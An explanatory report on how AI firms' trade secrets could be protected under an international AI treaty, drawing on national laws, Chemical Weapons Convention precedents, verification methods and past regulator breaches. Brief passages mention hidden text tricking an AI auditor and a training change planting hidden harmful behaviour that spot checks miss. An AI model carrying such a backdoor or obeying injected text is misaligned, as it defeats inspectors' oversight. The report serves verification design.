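No US agency had to pass information to the UK in this episode, because the firms normally gave AISI access themselves. The White House could still stop them from doing so, apparently without a legal order. After the June directive, Anthropic had good reason to take a White House request seriously. AISI could not require firms to hand over the models, and better security would not have resolved the objection, which was about who should test them first.

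Even if every firm trusted a treaty's inspectorate, a firm's home government could delay the inspectorate's access to a model until its own agencies had finished testing it. By then the model might already be in use. The treaty would therefore need a deadline for access as well as a duty to provide it.

### Chinese secrecy duties and intelligence agencies

For American firms, the hardest case is one where their information could reach China through a chain of treaties. Article 19 of China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services lets authorities inspect AI services and make providers explain the sources, size and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. But it also requires the institutions and staff involved to keep the commercial secrets they learn confidential, and bars them from leaking those secrets or unlawfully providing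 them to others.

This duty resembles Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, but it allows officials to provide secrets to others when another law authorises it. Several Chinese laws do:

- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and lets intelligence agencies request help from government bodies and companies.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state-security bodies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes.

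Scholars disagree about how much the general duty in the intelligence law adds to more specific powers. Either way, a Chinese national authority that received the example firm's data recipe would have no obvious legal ground for refusing a request for it from the Ministry of State Security. The law requires officers to protect commercial secrets, but a state agency can use a recipe without disclosing it to the public.

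Security findings would be at particular risk. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies that make software and other network products to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. It is unclear whether the rules would cover a jailbreak of an AI model, but they could cover a flaw in the software around it.

### The United States as seen by a Chinese firm

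A Chinese developer has similar reasons to distrust the US government. The National Security Act gives the Director of National Intelligence access to national-security intelligence that any federal agency collects, unless the President directs otherwise. Executive Order 12333 more broadly requires agency heads to give the director information relevant to national security, unless the law or the President makes an exception. Training logs from a leading Chinese laboratory would almost certainly count as relevant to national security.

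Intelligence agencies can also bypass the national authority. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a temporary power that Congress has repeatedly extended, has let the US government compel American communications providers to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. If a Chinese firm discussed its declaration through an American email service, the US government could obtain some of the same information from those emails.

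The firm would also worry that its logs could identify chips it should not have been able to buy. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, enforces US export controls on advanced chips and put the Chinese AI developer Zhipu on a restricted list in January 2025. The department could use such logs as evidence against the firm or its suppliers.

US law provides more independent checks on intelligence agencies, including courts and congressional committees, than Chinese law does. But many of these checks protect Americans more than foreigners, and a Chinese firm would rarely find out in time to object if an agency secretly used its information.

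In Britain, section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give information to the intelligence services for their functions without breaching a duty of confidence. AISI could therefore pass a firm's training details to an intelligence service without the firm's consent. In the EU, national security remains the responsibility of the member states, so the answer depends on national law.

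A confidentiality promise in a treaty would give a foreign competitor little assurance unless it also bound intelligence agencies. Each member state would have to forbid its national authority from giving these agencies material received under the treaty, and forbid the agencies from demanding it. Even then, the law could do little about spying that a state was willing to conceal.

### What would a treaty have to change?

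In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act requires authority to disclose the information, and a treaty would also need an exemption from export licensing for inspections. The Commerce Department's existing exception for some exports connected with Chemical Weapons Convention inspections could serve as a model.

Britain would need a law creating a national authority with the power to demand information from AI firms. The law should also authorise the authority to send that information abroad, since doing so could otherwise breach its duty of confidence to the firm.

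Several Chinese laws would require the government to approve transfers. The Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without government approval, and an inspectorate might count as such a body. China has also restricted exports of some AI technologies since 2020, including personalised recommendation systems.

The EU would have to join the treaty itself or amend Article 78(5). Its 2025 list of controlled dual-use technology has no entry for general-purpose model weights, so export controls would be a smaller obstacle than in the United States.

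Each kind of material would need further changes:

| Material | EU | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Express power to copy and send them | Export exemption that covers copies and remote access | Power to demand them | Approval under technology-export rules |
| Logs | Legal basis for sending users' personal data | Ban on use in unrelated export-control cases | Legal basis for sending users' personal data | Security review if they contain "important data" |
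| Training details | Clear duty to send the specified details | Express authority to disclose them, and an exemption for conversations with inspectors | Authority that overrides the duty of confidence | Approval under technology-export and state-secrets rules |
| Security findings | Exception to the duty to protect public security | Declassification, or a security agreement with the inspectorate | Consent from any foreign government that supplied them | Exception to the ban on sending undisclosed flaws abroad |

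A firm's consent could make some of these changes unnecessary. If the example firm agreed to the inspectorate receiving its data recipe, officials would normally not breach its confidence by passing the recipe on. But consent does not remove export controls or declassify a government's findings, and a firm under pressure from its own government may not feel free to consent.

The American export exemption would need particularly careful drafting, because if the Commerce Department could withdraw it by letter, inspectors would have no more security than Anthropic's foreign users had in June. But no administration is likely to give up all power to stop a dangerous transfer. The law could allow a short suspension in an emergency, require the government to give the inspectorate its reasons, and let the transfer resume automatically unless a court extended the suspension.

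## How would an international inspectorate protect what it sees?

The inspectors who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention protect commercial secrets mainly by leaving confidential material at the plant. An AI inspectorate could adopt most of their rules, but it would sometimes need to examine model weights, and researchers are still working out how to examine them without giving anyone a copy.

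### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned these weapons since 1997 and has more than 190 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. It inspects commercial plants as well as military sites because many ordinary chemicals can be used to make weapons. For example, ink makers use thiodiglycol as a solvent, but a chemist can also turn it into mustard gas.

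Most of the OPCW's secrecy rules are in two documents. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, is part of the treaty. The revised *Policy on Confidentiality* (OPCW, 2017) gives the details.

### From the plant to other governments

Suppose a company makes thiodiglycol and reports this to its national authority, which includes the plant in the country's annual declaration to the OPCW. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs to do its job, and must specify that information as precisely as possible. The OPCW therefore learns how much thiodiglycol the plant makes but not how the company keeps its costs down.

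Article 78 of the EU's AI Act has a similar rule, but the authority decides case by case what is strictly necessary. The Convention's negotiators specified in advance what declarations must contain, so a company knows what it will have to report.

The state that supplies confidential information chooses one of three classification levels. Declarations can have any of them. The AI examples in this table are suggestions:

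| Level | Harm from disclosure | Chemical examples | Possible AI equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the Convention | Routine confidential letters, general reports on inspections | Number of training runs declared |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished information on production processes | Layout of a data centre |
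| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, process diagrams, detailed customer lists | Data recipe, unpatched flaws |

The company has no right to choose the classification level, so it has to persuade its national authority to choose the one it wants. The classification then lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date, and the OPCW can't lower it without the state's written consent.

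Classification determines how carefully people must handle a document, but it doesn't stop the OPCW from sending it to other governments. Member states routinely receive each other's declarations, even those marked Highly Protected, because they need them to judge whether others are complying. The government of a competitor's home country can therefore lawfully read what a company declared. That government may use the information only for the purposes of the Convention and must protect it about as well as it protects its own comparable secrets.

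For an AI firm, a declaration's content would therefore matter more than its label. Other governments would learn little if the example firm had to declare only the total computing power it used, but every member state would receive the firm's data recipe if the declaration had to include it.

### What inspectors may record and take away

The most sensitive documents usually stay at the plant. The OPCW policy lists process diagrams, site plans, technical settings and customer lists among the papers that inspectors can read during a visit without taking them to The Hague. Inspectors must still protect what they read as if it were classified as Highly Protected. The plant can lock away documents that inspectors will need again.

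A facility agreement can adapt these rules to a particular plant. It sets out which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, how they take samples and where the plant stores confidential papers. An AI firm would want a similar agreement for each data centre, including rules on who operates the computers during an inspection.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention must not record unrelated information they learn by accident. Their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the OPCW may have to make it less sensitive before sending it to other states. Where possible, the OPCW also stores information in a form that does not directly identify the plant. This would protect AI companies less, because few of them can train a trillion-parameter model and a reader could often guess which company a file described.

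### Who can open the file in The Hague

OPCW staff of any rank can see confidential information only if they need it for their work. Each job description states how much access the job requires. To see Highly Protected material, staff also need written authorisation for the particular case.

The OPCW keeps a record of each time a staff member opens a confidential document. If a document leaked, investigators would have a list of suspects. The European Commission's rules on model evaluations contain no equivalent provision.

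OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the next five years. The Confidentiality Annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no end date. But this duty doesn't stop a former inspector from joining a competitor of a company they inspected, and experienced inspectors regularly have to find new jobs because staff can generally serve for only about seven years.

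Outside laboratories that analyse samples must sign secrecy agreements too, and the OPCW must tell the state concerned that they will have access.

### Choosing and refusing inspectors

The OPCW sends every member state a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities, ranks and qualifications. A state has 30 days after acknowledging the list to refuse anyone on it in writing, without giving a reason. If it says nothing, it has accepted them. An inspector it refuses can't take part in inspections there.

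A state can also object to an inspector it accepted earlier, and the objection takes effect after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, however, the state can't remove anyone from that team, so it can't delay the inspection by rejecting one inspector after another. If refusals leave too few inspectors for a country, the OPCW's Director-General refers the problem to the Executive Council, a committee of member states.

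The rules for office staff are weaker. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about activities there, but the Annex mentions no right to refuse the employee.

All these rights belong to the state. If a proposed AI inspector had recently worked for a competitor, the example firm would have to ask its government to object. A government might reject inspectors for political reasons but ignore commercial conflicts of interest. The United States could reject every Chinese inspector while accepting a British one who owned shares in the firm's main rival. A treaty could fix this by requiring inspectors to declare their financial interests and giving firms a short period to comment.

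### How managed access works

Managed access lets an inspected site hide what is unrelated to compliance. The Convention describes it in most detail for challenge inspections, which a state can request when it suspects another of cheating. No state appears ever to have requested one. At such an inspection, the host can:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment and displays
- log off computers
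- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain relevant chemicals
- ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas

If the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is happening there. It can't use confidentiality to conceal a violation.

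Suppose the thiodiglycol plant also has a reactor with a secret new catalyst. The company could cover the reactor and offer a sample of its output to be tested only for weapons-related chemicals. The inspectors would learn that the reactor isn't producing a weapon but wouldn't see the catalyst.

An AI firm could similarly hide its customer database or the code for an unrelated phone app. But if the treaty restricts how firms train models, the training code is the evidence, and hiding it would defeat the purpose of the inspection. The firm would need a way to let inspectors test the code without reading it.

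The state that requested the challenge inspection can also propose an observer. If the host agrees, the observer may see some confidential information, even though the observer's government may be hostile to the host. That government is then responsible for protecting the information.

### Why weights are harder to inspect than chemicals

A chemical inspector can often settle a question with a sample or a production record. A few grams of thiodiglycol may confirm that a plant makes what it declared without giving a competitor the factory, its workers or its customers. But a competitor who obtained a copy of an AI model's weights would have the product itself.

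Inspectors can check a chemical plant by comparing what it produced with what it sold, used and stored, and asking about any difference. This works because a company can't turn one tonne of a substance into ten. Inspectors can't count AI models in the same way, because a firm can copy a model's weights in an afternoon and still have the original.

Another difference, according to Uppsala University (2026), is that chemical inspectors can ask whether a substance is present, whereas AI inspectors may have to ask whether a capability is dangerous. This somewhat overstates the contrast, because chemical inspectors also have to judge the purpose of substances such as thiodiglycol, which is legal for some uses and illegal for others. But chemical inspectors have decades of experience with a fairly stable list of chemicals. Tests for dangerous capabilities are newer, and inspectors can't run them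 without using the model.

The risk to trade secrets depends on what the treaty prohibits. If it only limited the number of chips in a data centre, inspectors could count the chips without seeing any model weights. If it banned models that can help build biological weapons, inspectors would have to test the models. A negotiator who cares about trade secrets should therefore prefer rules that inspectors can check without access to the models, even if those rules are less precise.

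Disputes over secrecy can help prevent an inspection system from being created. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspectorate, and according to War on the Rocks, commercial confidentiality was one of the issues on which negotiations failed. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors checking for weapons may also see unrelated trade secrets in the plant.

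Nuclear disarmament offers a closer precedent for weights. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner can't reveal the design. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system called CIVET that analyses radiation from a warhead and gives inspectors only a positive or negative answer. Neither side can easily trust the machine, because the owner worries that it will leak the design and the inspector worries that it will always give the answer the owner wants. Researchers have worked on this problem for three decades and, according to the paper, have succeeded only with extremely simple electronics.

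### Secrecy in a draft superintelligence treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Cankaya's paper. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, which is less than many leading models already used in 2025. Smaller runs above 10²² operations would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site.

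To get approval, a state would have to report all the training code and data for the run. Several clauses protect this material:

- Staff of the treaty's technical body get supervised access, with logs and safeguards against copying.
- They can review code and data at the training site.
- Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices.
- Especially sensitive facilities can have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors.
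- Both the inspected and the requesting state must approve the members of a challenge inspection team.

These rules resemble those of the OPCW, but two other clauses weaken them. The first requires states to give the technical body checkpoints (saved versions of a model) on request, including the final model. The draft leaves the details to an annex, so it is unclear whether the checkpoints would have to leave the site. If they did, preventing inspectors from carrying out a hard drive would do little to protect the model.

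The second requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. If the body obtained the example firm's data recipe, the Chinese government would be entitled to it. Challenge inspectors are supposed to pass on only relevant information, but they would have to remove everything else before the technical body received it. By contrast, OPCW staff are not allowed to give other states everything they learn. Those states receive the declarations and findings they need to judge compliance.

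Scher and colleagues include this clause because they expect both powers to insist on checking compliance for themselves. That expectation is reasonable, but each power could check by running its own tests on material that stays at the firm. The researchers acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they accept that risk because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction.

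The ban could also make a leak more damaging. If nobody could lawfully train a better model, freely available models would stop catching up, and stolen weights might stay valuable for many years.

### Checking compliance without taking a copy

The most developed methods ask for less trust in the inspectors. Baker and colleagues group the options into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own:

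1. security features built into AI chips
2. network taps that record the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready but also the hardest to reconcile with trade secrecy, because an engineer in an interview can accidentally reveal a data recipe, which a power meter can't. The equipment in the first three layers could be designed to release very little, but it still has serious technical problems.

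Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss an option that would show inspectors almost no secrets. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore give each group of, say, 128 chips fast connections within the group but only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still serve customers, but they would be very inefficient for a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables and watch the chips but would not need to read any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

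Inspectors can use this method to confirm that a data centre isn't taking part in a large run, but not to learn how a firm carried out a run that the treaty allows. Scher and Thiergart note that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. A firm may therefore have to let more outsiders into its buildings.

### How to rerun part of a training run

Inspectors can check a permitted run by repeating small parts of it. The method starts with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the weights. The fingerprint of the example firm's two-terabyte model could be 32 bytes long.

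*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the training runs of scientists, shows how to use fingerprints for this purpose. It was not designed for treaties, but Cankaya's paper describes a sealed facility where rival states could do the rerunning. Combined, the two would work like this:

1. **Record.** The firm divides the run into segments of a fixed number of training steps. For each segment, it saves a checkpoint at the start, a list of the data used and the weights at the end.
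2. **Commit.** The firm combines the fingerprints of these records into a single one and sends it to the inspectorate. From then on, it can't alter a record without creating a mismatch.
3. **Choose.** The inspectorate selects segments using a random number that did not exist when the firm sent the fingerprint. The firm therefore can't know in advance which segments it will have to show.
4. **Load.** The firm copies the chosen records into a sealed room on its own premises. The room has no outside network connection except tightly controlled links. It contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the firm's side, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party.
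5. **Rerun.** Each set checks the records against the fingerprint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the weights that the firm recorded.
6. **Release.** If all the computers agree, a link sends out a short result that both sides can see. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

Many nuclear projects failed because they needed a machine that both sides trusted. The separate computers remove that need, because each side trusts its own and checks what the others send out. Glass splitters in the cables give both sides identical copies of every message, and inspectors can examine the splitters under a microscope.

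### How many segments do inspectors need to check?

If a firm falsified a fraction *p* of its segments, and inspectors check *n* of them at random, Cankaya gives the chance of finding at least one false segment as:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments are false and inspectors check 300:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or a 95% chance

The number of segments inspectors need to check hardly depends on the length of the run. For a run with 100,000 segments, they would repeat only 0.3% of the training. This estimate assumes that a check always detects a false segment.

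The method is much worse at finding a single bad segment. If the firm had altered one of the 100,000 segments, checking 300 would give inspectors a 0.3% chance of finding it. Random checks therefore suit rules on how much computing a firm uses or what most of its data contains, but they are unlikely to catch a brief change that gives the model a hidden harmful behaviour.

### What a successful check proves

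A successful check is strong evidence that the firm trained the model mostly as it declared. Inspectors can then confirm that customers are using the same model by comparing the fingerprint of the final weights with the fingerprint of the model on the firm's servers. The computers in the sealed room could also run safety tests on those weights.

The check doesn't prove that the firm declared every run, since the firm could train a second model elsewhere and save no records for the inspectorate. Inspectors would also have to account for the other chips in known data centres and look for hidden ones. This is why Cankaya wants network taps that fingerprint all traffic entering or leaving a group of AI servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a tap for a whole cluster's connection to the outside world. The tap can show that the firm's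 records are incomplete, but inspectors need other methods to establish whether the recorded activity was allowed.

A failed check doesn't prove that the firm cheated either. AI chips round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. *SciCheck* therefore compares how far the rerun ends from the recorded weights with how far the weights moved during the segment. Inspectors have to accept a difference large enough for honest firms to pass, but if it is too large, a firm can hide small changes in it.

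Cankaya suggests recording details such as the chip model, software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together, so that a rerun can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. *Training Witnesses* (2026) instead proposes a fingerprint that lets later inspectors match a checkpoint geometrically, rather than relying only on an exact match of every digit. This fingerprint could reveal more about the weights than an ordinary one, so it may need closer examination before a firm publishes it.

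### What the firm still reveals

The inspectorate never receives the weights or the data recipe, but it does learn some things about the firm. The number of fingerprints can show roughly how active the servers were. If the firm labels its records to make checks easier, the labels show which records come from training and which come from answering customers. Inspectors who install and examine the equipment also see how the firm has built its data centre.

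A dishonest inspectorate could try to get extra information out of the sealed room. Its computers have to process the weights, so it could program them to hide information in the timing of a message or to report a false error. The firm can counter this by re-sending every message through its own equipment at randomised times. A deliberate error can still leak one bit, the smallest unit of information, so Cankaya proposes that the two sides investigate once errors exceed a set limit.

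At one leaked bit per day, copying the weights of a model with 16 trillion bits would take billions of years. But one bit can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the example firm trained its model on another company's answers, so a limit that protects the weights very well could still let the most interesting facts in the data recipe leak.

Some treaty rules would also require a judgement inside the sealed room, for instance about whether the training data included dangerous biology. AI systems could read the data there and return a short verdict. Cankaya cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The firm would still have to agree to the list of questions, since someone could reconstruct much of the recipe from enough short answers. Inspectors would worry that text hidden in the data could trick the AI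 auditor into giving the wrong verdict.

### How ready are these methods?

No inspectorate could use the full system today. Cankaya presents it as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. The system is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors and take weeks or months to install, but no one has shown that this is possible. Engineers have built some of the parts, such as network taps for stock exchanges, but still have to test whether they can withstand a hostile government. Training is also harder to monitor than ordinary use because the chips exchange so much data.

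*SciCheck* would need changes too. It creates a fingerprint after each epoch (one full pass through the training data), and the scientist can then delete the checkpoints the inspector didn't choose. Large language models often see most of their data only about once, so the example firm might have to store checkpoints from the whole run unless fingerprints were created more often.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, found that many approaches were not yet ready for use at scale. It covers two alternatives that might make the sealed room simpler or unnecessary:

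- **Secure enclaves.** Some chips can run a program in a protected area and prove which program it was. But both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and current versions generally can't handle the largest models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces the memory problem by checking a few layers of a model at a time.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** These let a firm prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. They are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text, for a model with 13 billion parameters. The example firm's model is nearly 80 times larger.

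*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a third approach, a separate processor that monitors each AI chip and wipes its own secrets if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version might take less than two years to design and test, after which engineers could add it to existing chips. They expected most of the other methods they studied to need years of research in addition to design and testing.

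Firms could start with the fingerprints. They cost little to calculate, reveal almost nothing and would let inspectors check old training runs once a sealed room exists. The firm would have to keep the matching records until then. If the inspectorate chose 300 segments during training, and the firm saved the example model's weights at the start and end of each:

300 × 2 × 2 terabytes = 1,200 terabytes

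The other settings needed to resume training would take up more storage. A large AI company can afford the storage, but it would also have to protect up to 600 more versions of its weights from theft.

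## What happened when firms' secrets leaked, and what redress did they have?

Hackers have broken into several regulators that hold companies' secrets. No company is known to have received compensation in the cases described here. American and European law allow claims against the government only in limited circumstances. A company can't claim against the OPCW, but a US statute lets companies claim against the American government for what OPCW inspectors do.

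No theft of AI firms' information from CAISI, AISI or the AI Office seems to have become public by early December 2026, so the best evidence comes from bodies that hold the secrets of drug makers, chemical plants and banks.

### Vaccine files at the European Medicines Agency

In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced a cyberattack while it was reviewing the COVID-19 vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech. Both companies confirmed that the hackers had accessed documents from their regulatory submission, according to Security Affairs' *European Medicines Agency targeted by cyber attack*. The EMA's *Cyberattack on EMA* explained that the hackers got into only one IT application, but it contained documents belonging to several companies.

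Some of the files later appeared online. *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an article in the medical journal BMJ, reported that more than 40 megabytes were on the dark web and that anonymous senders had emailed copies to journalists and academics. The example firm's data recipe would fit into 40 megabytes several times over, although its model is 50,000 times larger than a leak of that size.

The European Medicines Agency found that the thieves had also edited what they published, combining emails from different users and adding titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. An AI firm could face the same problem if someone published selected lines from a safety test. The firm might have to publish more of the test to correct the impression.

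Reuters (2021) reported that the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant, citing sources close to the investigation, blamed a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies for the breach at the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The EMA informed the affected companies and supported a criminal investigation. No conviction or damages claim seems to have followed.

### An American database of chemical plants

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists. Plants had to report their dangerous chemicals, weak points and security plans through an online system. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder got into a device made by Ivanti that gave access to this system. CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect their Ivanti devices against known flaws days earlier.

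The intruder installed a tool for running commands on the device and used it several times over two days. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports no evidence that the intruder moved beyond the device or removed any data. The files were encrypted, and the intruder did not have access to the keys. Encryption would protect stored model weights in the same way, but testers normally have to decrypt weights to run the model.

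CISA's letter to the companies is dated 20 June, 146 days after it discovered the intrusion. The press had reported the intrusion in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. The letter covered information submitted since 2007, even though Congress had let the programme lapse in July 2023, and there would have been much less to steal if CISA had deleted the information promptly.

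CISA also asked the companies to help it warn employees and visitors whose details the companies had submitted for background checks. It offered many of these people 18 months of identity protection. CISA (2024) wrote that the companies' help would be "without compensation or opportunity to file a claim".

### A bank regulator's emails

In a more recent case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, discovered in February 2025 that intruders had been reading its staff's emails. Bloomberg reported that they had had access to about 100 mailboxes since mid-2023 without being noticed. In April the agency told Congress that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition.

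JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then reportedly stopped sending the agency some information electronically. Large banks can insist on safer channels because their regulator needs their cooperation every day. AI firms have similar leverage over CAISI and AISI while testing is voluntary, but they would have less under a treaty that compelled them to report.

### Russian officers in a hotel car park

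The OPCW's rules on handling documents did little to protect it from intelligence services. On 10 April 2018 four officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. They parked a hired car at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in the boot that could break into wifi networks and intercept users' login details.

Dutch intelligence, helped by a partner service, stopped the operation on 13 April while the equipment was running, and escorted the men out of the country the same day. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* says this prevented the officers from hacking the OPCW's systems. The men had also bought train tickets to Switzerland, and one of their laptops had been used to research a laboratory in Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW.

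The OPCW did not itself stop the attack. The OPCW (2018) noted that the Netherlands, as host country, is responsible for protecting the organisation's headquarters. An AI inspectorate would similarly depend on its host's intelligence services for security, so states might argue about where to put it.

One of the OPCW's confidential reports became public anyway. On 14 April Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read aloud from the Spiez laboratory's analysis of samples from the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Russia had secretly obtained the report, according to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, part of an online book about chemical attacks in Syria. Lavrov suggested that another chemical, BZ, had poisoned Skripal. The OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had used to check the laboratory's work.

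Russia was a member of the OPCW throughout, so the organisation's secrecy rules bound the same government that sent officers to break into its network. An AI treaty that included rival powers would carry the same risk.

### The OPCW's inquiry into its own inspectors

Officials caused the OPCW's other well-known breach. In March 2019 the OPCW concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma. Two months later a website published an internal assessment by an OPCW inspector that cast doubt on this conclusion.

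The OPCW hired outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) refers to two former employees as Inspectors A and B:

- **Inspector A** hired university professors to study two gas cylinders from Douma, although his team leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public information. It contained files marked Highly Protected. He also sent drafts from a personal email account and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.
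- **Inspector B** left the OPCW in August 2018 but kept discussing Highly Protected information with its staff.

Both refused to cooperate, and the investigators could not establish who had given the assessment to the website. Access logs can show who opened a file but not who later passed on a copy.

The OPCW censured both men. Inspector B, Brendan Whelan, appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. The tribunal found that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had sought, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026). Whelan (2026) writes that the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction. The tribunal did not rule on what had happened in Douma.

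A breach involving trade secrets would go through the same procedure as the leak of the Douma files, which were not a company's trade secrets. That procedure produced no award for anyone whose information had leaked, and the only known payment went to a man the OPCW had accused of breaching its rules.

### Thefts, leaks and the cases nobody hears about

Good network security, encryption and deletion are the better defences against intruders like those at the EMA, CISA and the bank regulator. Security clearances and prison terms for officials would not have stopped them. The people involved in the Douma leak had permission to see much of the material. Rules on owning shares in a competitor would not have prevented that leak, because the dispute was about the OPCW's findings, not money.

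These cases may understate the risk from officials relative to intruders, because spoken leaks are harder to detect. An engineer who describes a training method over dinner leaves none of the network traces that an intruder often leaves when copying files.

There have probably been more breaches of both kinds than the known cases. The thieves who stole from the EMA published what they took, but a competitor that wanted to use a data recipe would keep quiet. Intruders can also go undetected for more than a year, as they did at the bank regulator.

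Governments don't always disclose what they detect. The Dutch defence minister revealed the GRU operation nearly six months later, when American criminal charges were about to make the details public, and called the disclosure "highly unusual". At the OPCW, only people directly involved in an inquiry into a breach and any state that alleged the breach receive the full report. Other states can ask for an edited version.

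### Claims for money in the United States

A company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act when an American official leaks its secrets. In *Chrysler v. Brown*, the Supreme Court found no sign that Congress had wanted companies to enforce the Act. A reverse-FOIA suit can stop a planned disclosure but is little help after a leak, since the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't provide damages.

The Federal Tort Claims Act sometimes lets firms seek damages when an agency leaks their secrets. It makes the government liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work if a private employer would be liable under state law. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington let a drug company, Jerome Stevens, pursue such a claim after the Food and Drug Administration had put its manufacturing secrets on a public website. The government argued that the Act protects officials' policy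 choices from damages claims. The court rejected that argument because the law forbade officials to disclose trade secrets and so left them no choice to make.

This route would work less well for other leaks. An official who sells the example firm's data recipe for personal profit is probably not acting in the course of their work. After a hack, the firm would have to show that the agency was careless, and the agency would argue that security spending is a policy choice.

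Individuals can also sue under the Privacy Act. The government agreed to a $63 million settlement over breaches that included the theft of its background-check records. Companies can't use that law, but a firm with a binding testing agreement could sue for breach of contract. Few such agreements are public.

### When is a disclosure a taking of property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides. It objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

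The Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data:

| Date of submission | What the law said | Could disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of secrecy or exclusive use | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Companies could mark trade secrets, which the EPA could not disclose or use for competitors without consent | Yes, if the EPA broke this promise |
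| After 30 September 1978 | The law set out when the EPA could disclose or use data | No, if it followed those rules |

The Trade Secrets Act was already in force during the first period, but the Court held that it was not a promise of confidentiality to companies, because it only punishes officials who disclose information without authority.

If the example firm volunteers its data recipe to CAISI without any statutory promise, its position is roughly that of a company that submitted data before 1972. A cooperative research agreement would give it statutory protection. The last period matters most for a treaty, because if Congress openly provided that an inspectorate would receive data recipes, a firm that later submitted one could hardly claim to have expected it to be kept from the inspectorate.

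The Court said that Monsanto had submitted its later data voluntarily, in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. The firm could reply by citing *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, in which the Court refused to treat the right to sell ordinary produce as a special benefit for which the government could demand property in return. It could argue that training a model is equally ordinary. The government would compare powerful models with pesticides, which the Court in *Horne* distinguished from raisins because pesticides are hazardous. No court seems to have decided which comparison fits AI.

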